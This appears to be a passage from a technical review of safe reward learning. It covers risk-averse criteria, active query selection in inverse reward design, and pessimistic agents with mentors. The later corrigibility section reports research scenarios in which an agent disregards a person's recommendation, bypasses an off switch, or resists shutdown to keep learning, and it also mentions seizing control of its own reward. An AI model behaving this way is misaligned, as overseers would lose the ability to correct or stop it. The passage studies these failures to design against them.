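A robot that has never encountered gold has as little information about it as about lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect a risk-averse robot to avoid a pot of gold too.

Suppose a new route returns 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, while the familiar detour returns 6. The new route has a mean of 89, but its CVaR at α = 0.9 is −10, so the agent takes the detour. A higher α can't help, because CVaR at 0.9 already covers only the bad case. Lowering α to 0.8 does help here. The new route then scores 45, so the agent takes it, and still rejects the original shortcut, which scores −5.

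But this relies on a prior that already favours the new route. If returns of 100 and −100 are equally likely, the new route's mean return is 0, so even a risk-neutral agent takes the detour, which returns 6. An agent that could learn the new route's return before choosing would expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 6 = 53.

Two cautious planners in simulations by Liampas tended to stay near the start. One used the worst of 100 sampled rewards, and the other heavily penalised variance. Liampas calls this behaviour "blindness to success", and warns that a large enough variance penalty could make an agent choose a harmful action because its result is certain. For the original shortcut, the mean minus the variance is 7 − 81 = −74, so an agent using this rule would prefer a certain return of −50, even though the shortcut never returns less than −20. CVaR can't make this mistake because it is monotone.

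### Choosing what to ask

Asking a person can reveal whether an unfamiliar patch is lava or gold, which no risk criterion can do. People will answer only a limited number of questions, so the agent has to choose well which ones to ask.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the agent shows the designer a short list of reward functions and asks which one would lead to the best behaviour in a training environment. Mindermann and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller programming a flight-booking assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She penalises price and stops but forgets overnight flights. The assistant correctly picks a $7 non-stop flight, and she doesn't notice the omission. The assistant can't tell from her reward function what she thinks of overnight flights.

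The assistant then offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't buy either, but by choosing the $8 flight she shows that avoiding a night flight is worth at least $2 to her. Ordinary inverse reward design learns only which behaviour is best in training, whereas her answers to these questions also show how she ranks the alternatives.

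The agent selects the question with the highest expected information gain:

H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true reward r. If two equally likely hypotheses each predict a different answer with certainty, asking the question gains 1 bit. If the person would be indifferent between the options under both hypotheses, the answer is just as hard to predict, but the gain is zero.

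Short lists also make inference faster, because the normalising constant sums over only the few reward functions on the list. The agent solves the planning problem for a pool of 100 reward functions in advance, so it needn't plan during the conversation. There are about 75 million ways to choose five reward functions from 100. The algorithm adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the information gain, and this takes only about 500 evaluations. In the tests, this did as well as searching through 10,000 random lists.

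The agent can also ask the designer to set the weights of one or a few features while it holds the others fixed. These questions take more computation, up to a few seconds each, but each answer can rule out many more reward functions.

Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds of question on two tasks, choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each and navigating a 10 by 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The agent asked 20 questions about one training environment, and the researchers then measured its regret in 100 new ones. Even randomly chosen short lists led to lower regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and actively chosen lists did better still. The agent could also learn a quadratic reward from answers about simpler, linear reward functions, provided that its hypotheses included quadratic rewards.

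A computer program generated the answers using the same softmax rule and the same β that the inference assumed. The agent planned for the posterior mean, so the tests don't show how well these questions work alongside a risk criterion. The agent also can't learn about anything absent from the training environment, as with lava in inverse reward design.

### Questions about new environments

In Liampas's method, the agent addresses this last limitation by asking a person about the batches of environments it meets after deployment. The agent picks the list of reward functions that should reveal the most across the whole batch, and the person chooses the best one from the list for each environment.

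The tests used grids of 12 by 12 cells and a simulated person who knew the true reward. Liampas compared the method with active inverse reward design in a single environment, and counted how many answers the agent needed:

| Set-up | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| One environment | about 50 to get close, but never found the exact reward |
| Batches of 5 environments, 5 questions per batch | 30 |
| Batches of 5 environments, 1 question per batch | 15 |
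| Batches of 10 environments, 3 questions per batch | 10 |

In the last row, the agent asked one question, but the person had to answer it ten times. When Liampas instead collected one answer for the whole batch, the posterior did not converge on a reward function. A single answer is hard to interpret because a reward function that works best in one environment may be the worst in another.

Liampas tried four cautious planners as protection during learning, and the one that subtracted the variance with a coefficient of 1 worked best. In these tests, it still earned much less than the risk-neutral planner while the agent was unsure of the reward, and it caught up only at about the time the risk-neutral planner became optimal.

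In another test, features that had been zero in earlier batches began to vary in later ones. The agent needed about 40 answers to learn how to treat them all. Its feature vector had included these features from the start, so each already had a weight. The test doesn't show what happens when the vector has no entry for lava.

### Asking where the loss could be largest

Information gain counts every bit equally, even if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), instead has the agent ask for help where its current policy could lose the most reward. The agent first finds the best policy for the most likely reward function. For each state and each sampled reward function, it calculates how far that policy falls short of the best policy for the sampled function. It then takes the 95% quantile of the shortfalls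 in each state (the value at risk of the loss) and asks the person what to do in the state where this is highest. Like minimax regret, this measure doesn't depend on the zero point of each reward function.

An older method queries the state where the agent is least sure which action is best. In the gridworld example, it made two queries at states next to a blue cell, although the agent couldn't avoid blue from that side of the grid, whatever the answer. The risk-aware method made one query there and then moved on to a yellow cell.

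In random grids with 48 features, the risk-aware questions reduced the loss faster than the older method or random questions. In a grid with barriers, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss close to zero. The method can also show the person a trajectory and ask which parts were good. Here, a method based on information gain learned more from each question, but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds. (The conclusion of the paper describes this as three orders of magnitude, but it is nearly five.)

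The agent stops asking when the value at risk is below a chosen threshold in every state. In the running example, H1 is the most likely hypothesis, so the agent plans to take the shortcut, which would lose 26 relative to the detour under H2. With H2 at 10%, the value at risk is 26 and the agent asks. If H2 were at 4%, the value at risk would be zero and the agent would take the shortcut without asking, however large the loss under H2.

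Brown and colleagues tested the resulting bound in a table-setting task where a robot learned where to put a vase or a spoon. The bound stayed above the largest error the robot made in 200 test arrangements, and tightened with more demonstrations. But the demonstrations came from simulated rewards that the robot's hypotheses could represent. With colour-coded lava, the same wrong route would be optimal under every hypothesis, so the estimated loss would be zero and the robot would stop asking.

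### Will the agent keep listening?

An agent may stop asking while people still want to correct it. One hope is that uncertainty about the reward will make it accept correction anyway, because a person reaching for the off switch is evidence that carrying on would be worse than stopping. Obedience then depends on what the agent is uncertain about, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate about whether this is a strength or a weakness of the approach.

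*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes how this hope can fail. An agent chooses between an action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which, and they can recommend an action. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the agent thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The agent is still uncertain, but it will take the risky action whatever the person recommends, because both values are above 1. Maximising CVaR wouldn't help, because the worst value the agent considers is 2.

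The error and the −50 coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The gains in the other cases can't make up for this, since the most the person can get is 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey. Carey says a wrong prior would lead to the same problem "with trivial modification".

If the agent is built to obey the switch whatever it believes, the person can order the safe action, then switch the agent off if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. However, if the faulty agent can bypass the point where the switch works, it will. Compensating the agent for the reward it loses when switched off prevents this if bypassing the switch is slightly worse for the agent, but not if it is slightly better. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in an agent with no incentive to remove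 it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

Another argument is that deference will not last even if the agent learns correctly from its evidence. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Suppose three reward functions are equally likely. The best plan for each scores 10 under that function and 0 under the others, while a compromise plan scores 4 under all three. The person knows which function is right and can score 6 without the agent.

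If the agent must either act now or switch off, it switches off, because it expects 6 from switching off and 4 from acting. But if it can stay on, learn from the person and then act, it expects 10, so it has a reason to resist the switch even while it is uncertain. Once it has learned all it can, it acts on the mean of its remaining distribution over reward functions, as if it had been given a fixed reward function.

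Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that this is harmless if the true reward is among the three, because the person gets 10 instead of 6. It becomes dangerous when the true reward is missing, because the agent still expects 10 and treats the attempt to switch it off as evidence about which of the three functions is correct, when all of them are wrong. On this view, the problem is a prior that leaves out the true reward, and deference is a separate issue.

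That seems correct, but it doesn't justify the original hope. People want an off switch partly in case the designers got the prior wrong, and an agent whose obedience depends on its prior can't provide that protection. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that learns its reward from a person will shut down when it should. These conditions include that the person never requests shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows what the person has observed. The proof relies on the agent drawing the right conclusion from a request, which the agent in Carey's example fails to do.

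*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does not rely on reward uncertainty alone to make an agent obedient. It considers environments where an agent can switch itself off for zero reward, cause a catastrophe, or tamper with its reward to receive a very high constant reward for ever. It proves that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises expected reward meet five standard criteria for accepting correction across all such environments. It instead uses several reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety first and the task last, so that an error in the task reward can't outweigh an instruction to shut down. The safety rewards still have to be right, but they may be easier to check than a prior over everything a person might want.

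### Pessimism with a guarantee

Cohen and Hutter (2020) take the opposite approach in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They make the set of hypotheses so broad that it always includes one that predicts the danger. Each hypothesis is a world-model that predicts the agent's observations and rewards. The agent selects world-models from most to least probable until their total posterior probability exceeds a chosen threshold b, then maximises its worst expected return among them. In the running example, it would leave out H2 at b = 0.85 and take the shortcut, but include H2 at b = 0.95 and take the detour.

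The guarantee concerns events that have never happened. For any such event that is simple enough to compute, the set includes a model that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Because the event hasn't happened, this model fits the data as well as the true one, so experience can't rule it out. As long as the agent keeps the model in its set, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible. The agent therefore does something else or, if every option scores zero, hands the decision to a mentor.

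The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time on its own initiative is at most

(1 − b)/w

where w is the prior probability of the model that predicts disaster. If w is one in 100,000, keeping this risk below 1% requires b to be at least 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a while at the start can increase w, because the agent learns more about the true world. Raising b works here, although raising α didn't help with colour-coded lava, because every relevant disaster has some prior probability.

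The mentor also keeps the agent from being too cautious to be useful. At each step, the agent samples a world-model and a guess at the mentor's policy from its posterior. It asks for help if the sampled value of following the mentor exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. In their example of an agent that outperforms its mentor, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

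Cohen and Hutter argue informally that pessimism could also discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types in the reward as a number. The agent might consider one model in which the number counts and another in which the operator's satisfaction counts. Taking over the keyboard scores badly under the second model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent wouldn't do it. They don't claim to have settled this, and say that the worry deserves more weight than their reassurance.

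The proofs require the true world and the mentor's policy to be among the hypotheses, so misspecification is still possible in principle. This assumption is mild if the hypotheses include every world a computer could simulate, but then no computer could carry out the planning. The agent is practical only with a very simple set of models. The performance results also don't establish how long learning takes. The agent observes its reward at every step, unlike an agent that has to infer its reward from people.

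The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones. If nobody has ever picked up a pot of gold, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave it for the mentor to try first, but it hands control to the mentor less and less often.
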